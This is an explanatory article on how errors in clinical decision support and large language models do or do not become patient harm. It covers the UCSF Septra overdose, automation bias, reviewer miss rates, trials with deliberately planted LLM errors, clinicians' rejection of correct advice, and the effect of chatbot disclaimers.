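# Testing the human-AI interface: how a model's error does or does not become harm in medicine

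## How does a wrong output become an injury?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, alerts, drafts or risk scores, such as a warning that a dose is too high or a draft reply to a patient's message. Most of it appears inside the electronic health record, the software where hospital staff keep notes, results and orders. Some of it now runs on large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Patients also ask these models medical questions without going through a clinician.

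All such systems make mistakes, but a mistake harms nobody until someone acts on it. The pipeline consists of the data feeds, model, display, reviewer and later checks that come between the patient's data and that action. How much harm a wrong output does depends heavily on the parts after the model. An accident at a San Francisco hospital in 2013 shows how those parts can fail one after another.

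### The Septra overdose

A 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Benioff Children's Hospital swallowed about 39 antibiotic pills at one sitting. The correct dose was one pill, as the physician Robert Wachter confirmed in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The accident involved an ordinary electronic health record, a dispensing robot and a barcode scanner, but no AI model. Wachter, who worked at the hospital and later spoke with the nurse involved, built the book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

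The boy had a rare genetic disease, NEMO deficiency syndrome, and had come in for a routine colonoscopy. His medicines that evening should have included a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Wachter's book traces the error from when the order was entered to when the boy swallowed the pills, and Salber's review of the book, *Hope, Hype and Harm at the Dawn of Medicine's Computer Age* (2015), summarises the steps. A pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her original order so that the dose would come to 160 mg. She typed 160 without noticing that the unit on the screen was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the system multiplied her figure by the boy's weight. The resulting order was for 38½ pills instead of one, which implies that he weighed about 38½ kg.

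Accounts differ on why the screen was set to mg/kg. Salber writes that the unit defaulted to the one last used. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, describes mg/kg as the default for children under 40 kg. Both could be right if the first order defaulted to mg/kg because the boy weighed less than 40 kg and the second order kept that unit. EyeWorld also says the pharmacist entered the dose, which conflicts with Wachter's own account. Some accounts give the pill count as 38½ and others round it to 39.

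An overdose alert then appeared on the doctor's screen, and she clicked out of it. The pharmacist did the same with another alert. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter asks outsiders not to call them careless before learning how many alerts staff received. UCSF's doctors were getting 30,000 a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts because most of them are irrelevant. In this case, colleagues had told the doctor to ignore the alerts, according to *Alert Fatigue*, a US government primer from AHRQ PSNet.

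The order went to the robot, which dispensed the pills. EyeWorld, drawing on Wachter's account, notes that a person counting out the pills for one child might have stopped to ask a question.

That left the nurse, who had been at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. She had only given Septra as a liquid or intravenously before. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) recounts that the number of pills bothered her, but she decided not to ask the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scan showed a dose of 39 pills. She thought the boy might be on some research programme. The boy didn't object because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Later he became anxious and mildly confused and felt numb all over. He then had a grand mal seizure and stopped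 breathing, but he recovered.

The barcode scan compared the pill in the nurse's hand with the order in the record, so it could not detect an error in the order itself. The robot had the same weakness. Once the pharmacist had dismissed the alert, the robot and the scan were the only technology left, and neither added any independent information about how much Septra a boy of that size should get. The nurse nevertheless took the scan as a second opinion. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter says it was "enough for her to go ahead".

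The dose-checking software, on the other hand, detected the overdose and displayed a correct warning to two qualified people. Anyone testing the software by itself, by counting how many dangerous orders triggered an alert, would have recorded a success.

AHRQ PSNet also describes a second, similar case with a milder outcome. A hospital's ordering system set phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, to three times a day by default. A busy resident who did not know the system accepted far too high a dose and overrode the alert. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert of its own, and the community pharmacy did not question 500 mg three times a day. The patient suffered temporary poisoning. The hospital then changed the default to once daily.

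Failures can also start before a reviewer sees the model's output, even when the model makes no wrong diagnosis. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a white paper from the British professional body for ergonomics, describes how clinics in Thailand adopted a Google Health system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system had matched specialists in a retrospective study. In the clinics, poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and the system rejected images that human readers could still screen. Staff retook photographs several times, patients got referrals they did not need, and queues built up whenever the internet connection slowed.

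### Automation bias

The nurse's reliance on the scan is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the idea came from aviation research and later moved into medicine. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in computerised cockpits and described the bias as a mental shortcut, in which people rely on the machine's cues instead of searching carefully themselves. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system gave no prompt.

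An experiment that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran for NASA, reported in *Automation*, shows both kinds. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. The aided students missed 2.44 of those six on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The aided students followed the bad recommendation 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times.

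The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided group, so removing the aid would have made things worse on balance. Its members also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They relied on it anyway, which suggests that a person can be sceptical of a system and still not check the gauge.

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. The older literature calls them misuse and disuse, a distinction that the review *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to Parasuraman and Riley in 1997. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. In the Septra case, both failures occurred in a single order. The doctor and the pharmacist under-relied on a correct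 alert, and the nurse over-relied on an incorrect dose. Encouraging staff to trust the software more might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but it would not have helped the nurse.

These words describe behaviour but do not explain it. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" suggests a fault in the person, which steers organisations towards more training or new procedures when the cause may lie elsewhere. The nurse, for example, had doubts, but her superior was busy and she had a scanner, so she used it.

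### The chain as arithmetic

The steps from output to injury can go into one line, where the vertical bar means "given that":

expected injuries = outputs × P(wrong) × P(reviewer misses it | wrong) × P(later checks miss it and it injures | reviewer missed it)

The third factor is the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer does not correct. The fourth combines whether anyone catches the error later and whether it is the kind that causes injury.

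Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to draft 10,000 messages to patients. The figures in this example are invented, although researchers have measured miss rates for drafts of this sort. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, that makes 200. If clinicians miss the errors in 65% of those, 130 wrong messages are sent. If 10% of those cause an injury, 13 patients are harmed.

| Scenario (invented figures) | Drafts wrong | Missed by reviewer | Injurious once missed | Expected injuries per 10,000 |
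|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 65% | 10% | 13 |
| Model error halved | 1% | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Miss rate cut to 20% | 2% | 20% | 10% | 4 |
| Model error halved, reviewers relax | 1% | 90% | 10% | 9 |

Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them by the same proportion prevents the same number of injuries. Better reviewing prevents more injuries in the third row only because going from 65% to 20% is a larger cut than a halving. Experiments are needed to find out whether a hospital could achieve that cut and how much of clinicians' time it would take.

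The last factor may not be small, even though hospitals have many checks. *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, by Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues, followed children on chemotherapy at a specialist hospital in Mexico. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of the errors that began in prescriptions, and about 95% of wrong-dose errors continued through the medication system. There were 12.2 injuries from overdoses for every 100 children on treatment. The study covered one hospital and one disease and involved no AI, but one would hope for unusually careful checking in chemotherapy.

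The formula leaves out omission errors if "outputs" means only the alerts or drafts that someone sees, so a case in which the software should have raised an alert but did not has to count as a wrong output. The formula also leaves out under-reliance entirely. A clinician who discarded every draft would have a miss rate of zero, but would also discard the 9,800 good ones, some of which might have spared a patient harm. A fair assessment of a reviewer needs both the miss rate and the share of good drafts discarded.

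Red teaming means deliberately searching for ways a system fails before those failures do damage. Testers can estimate P(wrong) by asking a model difficult medical questions and counting the bad answers, but this doesn't test the later steps between a wrong output and an injury. To estimate the miss rate, they need to observe people working at screens much like their usual ones, and they need to know which outputs are wrong. They can do this by planting known errors in the pipeline and seeing whether anyone catches them.

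### When a better model makes reviewers relax

The second row of the table assumes that clinicians check the model's output as they did before it improved. In the fourth row, the miss rate rises from 65% to 90% as the model's error rate halves. This leaves 9 injuries instead of 6.5, so more than a third of the expected reduction in injuries is lost.

AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, cautions that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI tool rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it does make. Most of the background research is on operators other than clinicians. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study that varied a system's reliability and found that people detected more of its failures when it failed more often. Even with the unreliable versions, they caught fewer errors than people doing the job by hand.

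A field experiment on recruiters comes closer to what a clinician does when reviewing AI advice. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each for a job that needed mathematics. The applicants' mathematical skill had been measured, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone, while others got recommendations from an AI of randomly assigned quality and knew how good it was. Those with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to pick the candidate the AI recommended. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

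Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model of effort. Looking closely at a résumé takes effort, so the recruiter does it only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt, which happens less often as the AI becomes more precise. Joint accuracy is therefore high when the AI is useless, because the human does all the work, and high again when the AI is perfect, but lower in between. The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always gets the answer right, which isn't true of doctors. Dell'Acqua argues that relaxing this assumption changes the shape of the curve but doesn't remove the tradeoff between AI precision and human effort.

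*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the rate at which errors escape a reviewer who knows the model's true error rate and stops checking when further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. The longer the reviewer looks, the more likely they are to find an error that is there, but with diminishing returns. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error, R the time to repair it, and c the harm from an error that escapes, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only while the model's error rate q exceeds a threshold, q† = κ/(c − R). Above the threshold, errors escape at the rate q† however good or bad the model is, so a better model makes the work faster without reducing the rate of escaped errors.

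The second and third factors in the chain therefore move in opposite directions and cancel. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. With a model that errs 2% of the time, the reviewer checks for a little over four minutes and misses about 42% of errors. With a model that errs 1% of the time, the reviewer checks for less than a minute and misses about 85%. In both cases, about 85 of every 10,000 outputs are wrong and get through, so halving the error rate saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the process safer. Further improvement in the model reduces the number of errors that escape only below the threshold, where the reviewer stops checking.

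That result applies to an idealised worker and holds exactly only under a particular law of detection. It also treats the downstream harm as if it fell on the reviewer, when in medicine most of it falls on the patient. A reviewer who trusts the model more than it deserves does worse than the ideal one. Lijo tested this in an experiment without human participants, using an AI system to review briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

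People report something similar about themselves. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking less when they were rushed, when little was at stake, or when they had come to trust the system. One checked its work at first and then stopped, saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another went back to checking after the AI cited an article that did not exist. The interviewees were not clinicians, and self-reports about checking are weaker evidence than a count of the errors people missed.

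Reviewers usually come to trust a model after seeing too few cases. In a conversation excerpted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for catching an error by an AI that was right the last 20 times. A run of 20 correct outputs rules out only error rates above roughly 14% (at 95% confidence), even though it feels like a track record. A model that is wrong 2% of the time will produce such a run about two times in three. Lijo calculates that establishing an error rate below 0.85% would require auditing 352 outputs and finding no errors.

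When reviewers relax because a model has improved, they do not always cancel the gain. In the invented figures, where reviewers start by missing 65% of errors, halving the error rate would reduce injuries from 13 to 10 even if reviewers stopped checking and missed everything. The miss rate has more room to rise when reviewers are careful. In the third row of the table, they miss only 20% of errors and 4 patients are harmed. If the model's error rate then halves and the miss rate rises to 50%, injuries rise to 5. A better model causes more injuries overall whenever the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, which is most likely where reviewers were checking well.

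*Transparent systems, opaque results*, by contrast, summarises research on diagnostic automation in which people relied more on more reliable systems, but by less than the added reliability warranted. They were less accurate than they could have been because they overruled correct advice. The same clinician can miss a rare error and also override a sound recommendation, so the benefit of a falling error rate can be lost through under-reliance as well as through missed errors. A miss rate therefore applies only to the particular people and model tested, and a hospital that measured it with last year's version would have to measure it again after the upgrade.

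## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Researchers measure a miss rate by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong and counting how many act on it. Most use vignette studies, in which participants make decisions about written, usually fictitious, patient cases. The results vary widely. In one survey, only one GP in ten rejected a wrong diagnosis of a skin lesion, while in a larger study of dermatologists, wrong advice lowered accuracy by just 7%. The studies differ in who took part, how well participants could judge the cases without help, and what the researchers counted as following the advice.

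### Errors planted in ChatGPT's answers

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the most direct test with an LLM, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. NEJM AI published it in 2026, after a preprint entitled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their usual reference sources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had error-free recommendations for all six vignettes. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six.

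The physician Azra Bihorac describes one of these errors in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (2026). A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the link between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited a recording of the muscles' electrical activity (an electromyogram) that the doctors had never received. A doctor could have caught the error from the antibodies or by looking for the electromyogram.

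Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. Bihorac reports the same averages from the NEJM AI version. The gap is 11.6 percentage points before statistical adjustment and 14.0 after, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

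These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the control group on the three sound cases, they got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the flawed ones, compared with about 90% of cases with sound advice. The effect on doctors who read a planted error was probably larger, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

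The trial is small, and its evidence on flawed advice comes from 22 doctors who each read three flawed cases, for 66 readings in all. As Bihorac points out, it can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor took the course. It does show that doctors can still be misled by flawed advice after 20 hours of training.

### Sixty patients with the wrong labels

In practice, doctors can also notice a bad recommendation by seeing what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors learn from outcomes that contradict an AI. They recruited doctors online and showed them 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to an unproven drug and the other 30 less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether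 the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 doctors after exclusions, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both (70 minus 20), but they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

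The AI's label helped produce the evidence that seemed to confirm it, because the doctors treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and so more of them recovered. Applying the programmed recovery rates to the doctors' average choices gives a recovery rate of about 65% for these patients and 48% for the others. The AI would therefore have seemed right to anyone who compared the two groups as a whole. To find the mistake, a doctor had to compare only the treated patients in each group. The second group had only about 17 of them, so chance could easily distort the comparison for any one doctor, though these distortions should have largely cancelled out over 105 doctors. At these rates, a real clinic would have lost about five recoveries for every 30 patients the AI had marked as less sensitive.

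In the second experiment, the doctors did not have this excuse. The drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, whichever label they had, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 doctors gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. On average, each doctor left about 25 of 60 patients untreated and saw most of them recover. Vinas and colleagues attributed the belief that the drug worked to a causal illusion, in which a treatment seems to work because it is used often and the illness often clears up by itself.

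Doctors who thought the AI was more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels. The researchers measured this only in the first experiment, but the result fits Skitka's flight simulations, where students underrated their automated aid yet still relied on it.

It was reasonable for the doctors to follow the labels at first, since they had no patient histories and nobody had told them that the AI might be wrong. Their failure was to keep following the labels after 60 outcomes had given them grounds for doubt. It is unclear how far this applies to a ward, where doctors have other evidence about a patient but rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each within seconds of the decision.

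### Whether experience protects

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) suggests that experienced clinicians follow wrong advice less often, but still too often. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
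|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would have seen little difference between trainees and veterans. Their performance differed more when the suggestions were wrong, but even the veterans got fewer than half of those cases right.

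The survey of GPs, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), found a similar pattern. Fifty GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with the diagnosis. GPs who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. A GP without that knowledge has little basis for overruling the tool, and deferring to it may be sensible if it is usually right.

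Specialists judging images in their own field, by contrast, mostly kept to their own answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 images, first unaided and then with AI advice. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%, increasing by 3% when the advice was correct and falling by 7% when it was wrong. They relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have protected them.

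Even this cautious group lost more from a wrong suggestion than it gained from a right one. On those figures, the tool would improve overall accuracy if fewer than about three in ten suggestions were wrong. Dermatologists in their first five years benefited about as much as more established ones. That comparison combines right and wrong advice, so it doesn't contradict Dratsch's finding that experience matters when the advice is wrong.

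### Distrusting advice and accepting it anyway

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured how much clinicians trusted AI advice separately from whether they accepted it. The pilot study had 68 participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each worked through 21 short vignettes with an AI recommendation, which was correct in 10 and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for a good decision and lost ten for a bad one.

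Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before anyone told them which were wrong. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, but some of these rejections were decisions they failed to record before a time limit. Excluding all unrecorded decisions, they rejected 13% of the correct recommendations and accepted 52% of the wrong ones.

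By the end, participants had seen from the feedback that the AI failed more often than it succeeded, yet they still accepted much of its wrong advice. Some may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they had no better idea, rather than out of blind faith in the AI, since the study did not record what they would have decided alone. Choudhury and colleagues also caution that lower average trust does not prove that any particular person spotted an error and then accepted it. The sample was small, participants reported their own professional status, and only nine were physicians, too few to draw conclusions about physicians in general.

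Trust questionnaires are cheap and common, but they can mislead anyone assessing a system. A hospital could survey its staff, find them sceptical of bad recommendations, and still have a miss rate of 50%.

### Is this automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to reading Qazi's trial as evidence of automation bias, in which doctors check advice too little because it comes from a machine. They argue that any wrong information degrades reasoning, so the drop in scores after bad advice need not be specific to machines. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis, or a confident but mistaken colleague, might have misled the same doctors just as badly.

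The trial's design cannot rule out the objection. Qazi's team registered it as *Trust or Verify?*, with the aim of measuring automation bias, but both groups had access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The difference between their scores therefore combines the benefit of sound advice with the harm of flawed advice. Suppose doctors working alone would have scored 80% on the same cases. Then sound advice raised scores by about 5 points, and flawed advice lowered them by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, flawed advice did no harm compared with having no advice, and the whole gap came from the benefit of sound advice. A trial would need additional groups to separate these possibilities, and then to separate the effect of a machine's advice from that of advice from other sources.

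| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Right AI advice against no advice | Benefit of good advice |
| Wrong AI advice against no advice | Damage done by bad advice |
| Wrong AI advice against the same wrong advice attributed to a human specialist | The part of the damage that comes from the source being a machine |

The wrong advice would have to be worded identically whether it was labeled as coming from an LLM or a colleague, because an LLM's fluent paragraph and a colleague's two-line note differ in length and style as well as source. A group that received correct advice attributed to a human would also help. Without it, a difference between the labels might only mean that doctors follow one source more than the other, regardless of the advice's quality.

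In a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac describes, 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. So wrong advice can be worse than none, at least for that task. Advice from a biased human colleague might have lowered their accuracy just as much.

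A randomised study of internal medicine faculty, summarised in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), varied whom the physicians believed the advice came from. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whatever the perceived source. If the same holds when the advice is wrong, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the machine label adds little. But doctors could adopt good advice equally from both sources and still be slower, or quicker, to question a machine's mistakes than a human's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026), an experiment on ethical dilemmas, found a small preference for human experts that appeared only when participants knew the source. However, it measured how useful people found the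 advice, not whether they caught errors in it.

Before the study with the 60 patients, Vinas and colleagues ran a version with members of the public. In that version they did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI, yet the participants made the same mistakes. This is some evidence that the error does not depend on believing that the labels come from an AI. Comparing the two studies cannot isolate the AI's contribution, however, because both the participants and the description of the labels changed.

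On balance, the objection is right about the cause, and the experiments on clinicians described here mostly measure over-reliance, not automation bias in the strict sense. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. If doctors trust advice more because it comes from a machine, a hospital might try to reduce that trust. If they are vulnerable to any plausible wrong suggestion, telling them to be wary of AI will help less than giving them an independent source of information, which the nurse in the Septra case lacked. But the distinction makes no difference to the patient who receives the wrong diagnosis, because the miss rate is the same either way.

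### When clinicians reject correct advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, also harms patients, and it matters more as models improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists classified images for melanoma before and after seeing an AI classifier's opinion. In 27% of cases, the classifier was right and the dermatologist's first answer was wrong. The dermatologists kept their wrong answer in 54% of those cases.

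*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), found something similar with text. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and physicians with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the model alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that scored much higher than they did, perhaps because they disbelieved its answers or didn't know what to ask it.

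Models have since improved further relative to doctors on cases of this kind. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (October 2026) reported that Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a JAMA essay from August 2026 in which Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued that doctors who oversee such systems are likely to make care worse. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining humans with AI improved on the human's performance when the human was the stronger of the two, but lowered performance when the AI was stronger. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI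 did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the problem to a loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI and to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject find such aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. In the nurse-dominant pilot, reviewers rejected half the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones. Suppose rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right answer, and rejecting a right one always leads to a wrong answer. If a model is right 92% of the time, reviewers with these rates would correct 4 of its 8 errors in every 100 cases but replace about 15 of its 92 right answers with wrong ones, lowering accuracy to about 81%. They would improve on the model only if it were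 right less than about 75% of the time.

The second assumption is pessimistic, since a clinician who rejects a correct answer may reconsider and accept it. The pilot's participants had also learned to expect a bad AI, and might have rejected fewer correct answers from a good one. Counting errors also leaves out how serious each one is. A reviewer who wrongly rejects several harmless recommendations but stops one 39-fold overdose may be well worth having.

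As its authors acknowledge, most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, in which someone has already gathered and written down the relevant facts. In one study it cites, the physicians who were compared with Microsoft's diagnostic system worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A few studies since 2024 have found doctors matching or beating AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder. Medical Economics reports that one co-author runs a health AI company and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI. These interests are a reason to look at the underlying studies, though they don't refute the argument.

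Doctors do not always resist a model's advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice, and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, from 47% to 65% for those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% for those who saw a Black woman. When asked where to send the patient, only 12% gave the right answer at first (full-dose aspirin and the emergency department), so a reviewer who had insisted on an independent judgement on that question would usually have been wrong.

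Social pressure may discourage such revisions outside the laboratory. In a randomised experiment reported by Medical Economics (2025), 276 clinicians rated a physician who appeared to rely on generative AI as less skilled and less competent. Ratings fell less when the physician used AI only to verify a decision. Fear of liability might instead encourage clinicians to follow AI advice.

Clinicians therefore show no general tendency to over-rely or under-rely on advice. The GPs accepted almost any diagnosis of a skin lesion, the dermatologists in 2020 rejected more than half the corrections they needed, and the nurses made both mistakes in a single sitting. Urging all of them to be more sceptical would help the GPs but make the dermatologists' under-reliance worse. It is safer to improve their ability to tell right advice from wrong, which a miss rate alone cannot measure.

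### Results from superseded models

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. Qazi's doctors used GPT-4o, both of Goh's trials used GPT-4, and the melanoma classifier dates from 2020. This matters less for planted errors, because the researchers chose what was wrong and so measured how doctors respond to a given mistake, not how often the model makes one. Dratsch's radiologists and the physicians with the 60 patients were not using a working AI. Qazi's team has since repeated the exercise with the newer ChatGPT-5.1 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 physicians. Those who saw extra cues about the reliability of each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so physicians given flawed advice from a newer model evidently still had room to do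 better.

A newer model does change the kind of error that reaches the doctor. Anyone who checks can easily catch an invented electromyogram. If better models make subtler errors, clinicians will catch fewer of them than these experiments suggest. The models' reputation has also changed, and doctors who have watched an AI outperform them may trust it more than Qazi's participants did in 2025.

If GPT-4 could already outperform the doctors who consulted it, ignoring a current model's correct advice does more harm than the older studies of under-reliance show.

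A model update can also turn good advice into bad. The versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024 sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days when Goh and colleagues gave them the heart case, instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. Before seeing any advice, 62% of the physicians had given the same wrong answer, and those versions could have confirmed it for a physician who checked.

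## Do disclaimers change what people do?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that the model can be wrong, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". This disclaimer does not change the model's answers, so it can prevent an injury only by changing what the reader does.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for her, and it wrongly says yes but includes a disclaimer. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. The disclaimer protects her only if she notices it, doubts the answer, checks it elsewhere, finds and understands a sound source, and then doesn't take the ibuprofen. If 70% of the people who reached each of these five steps completed it (an invented figure), the disclaimer would protect 17% of patients. Larger type that made everyone notice the disclaimer would raise that share only to 24%.

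*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) uses three terms for how people respond to an answer. Scepticism is recognising that the answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, though an attempted check can fail. Reliance is letting the answer affect the decision. People don't always go through these in order. Someone can reject an answer without checking it, or doubt it and follow it anyway, as Choudhury's pilot suggested.

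Blanchard and his co-authors reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks such as choosing a car or reaching a diagnosis. All 18 tabulated studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a warning fails in one of these studies, it is therefore usually unclear which of these three steps failed. General warnings that errors are possible had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions reviewed. One experiment, by Spearing and colleagues, does show which step failed. Discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had generated.

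### The ChatGPT notice among medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three vignettes, all written to include signs of two diagnoses, and chose between the two. Whichever diagnosis a student picked, the next screen showed an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other one was correct. One group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information, while the other group saw no notice. Both groups could then change their answers.

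Students changed their diagnoses about as often with the notice (15.9%) as without it (15.3%). Among students who kept their first answer, 60% of those who had seen the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, but the notice may have made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

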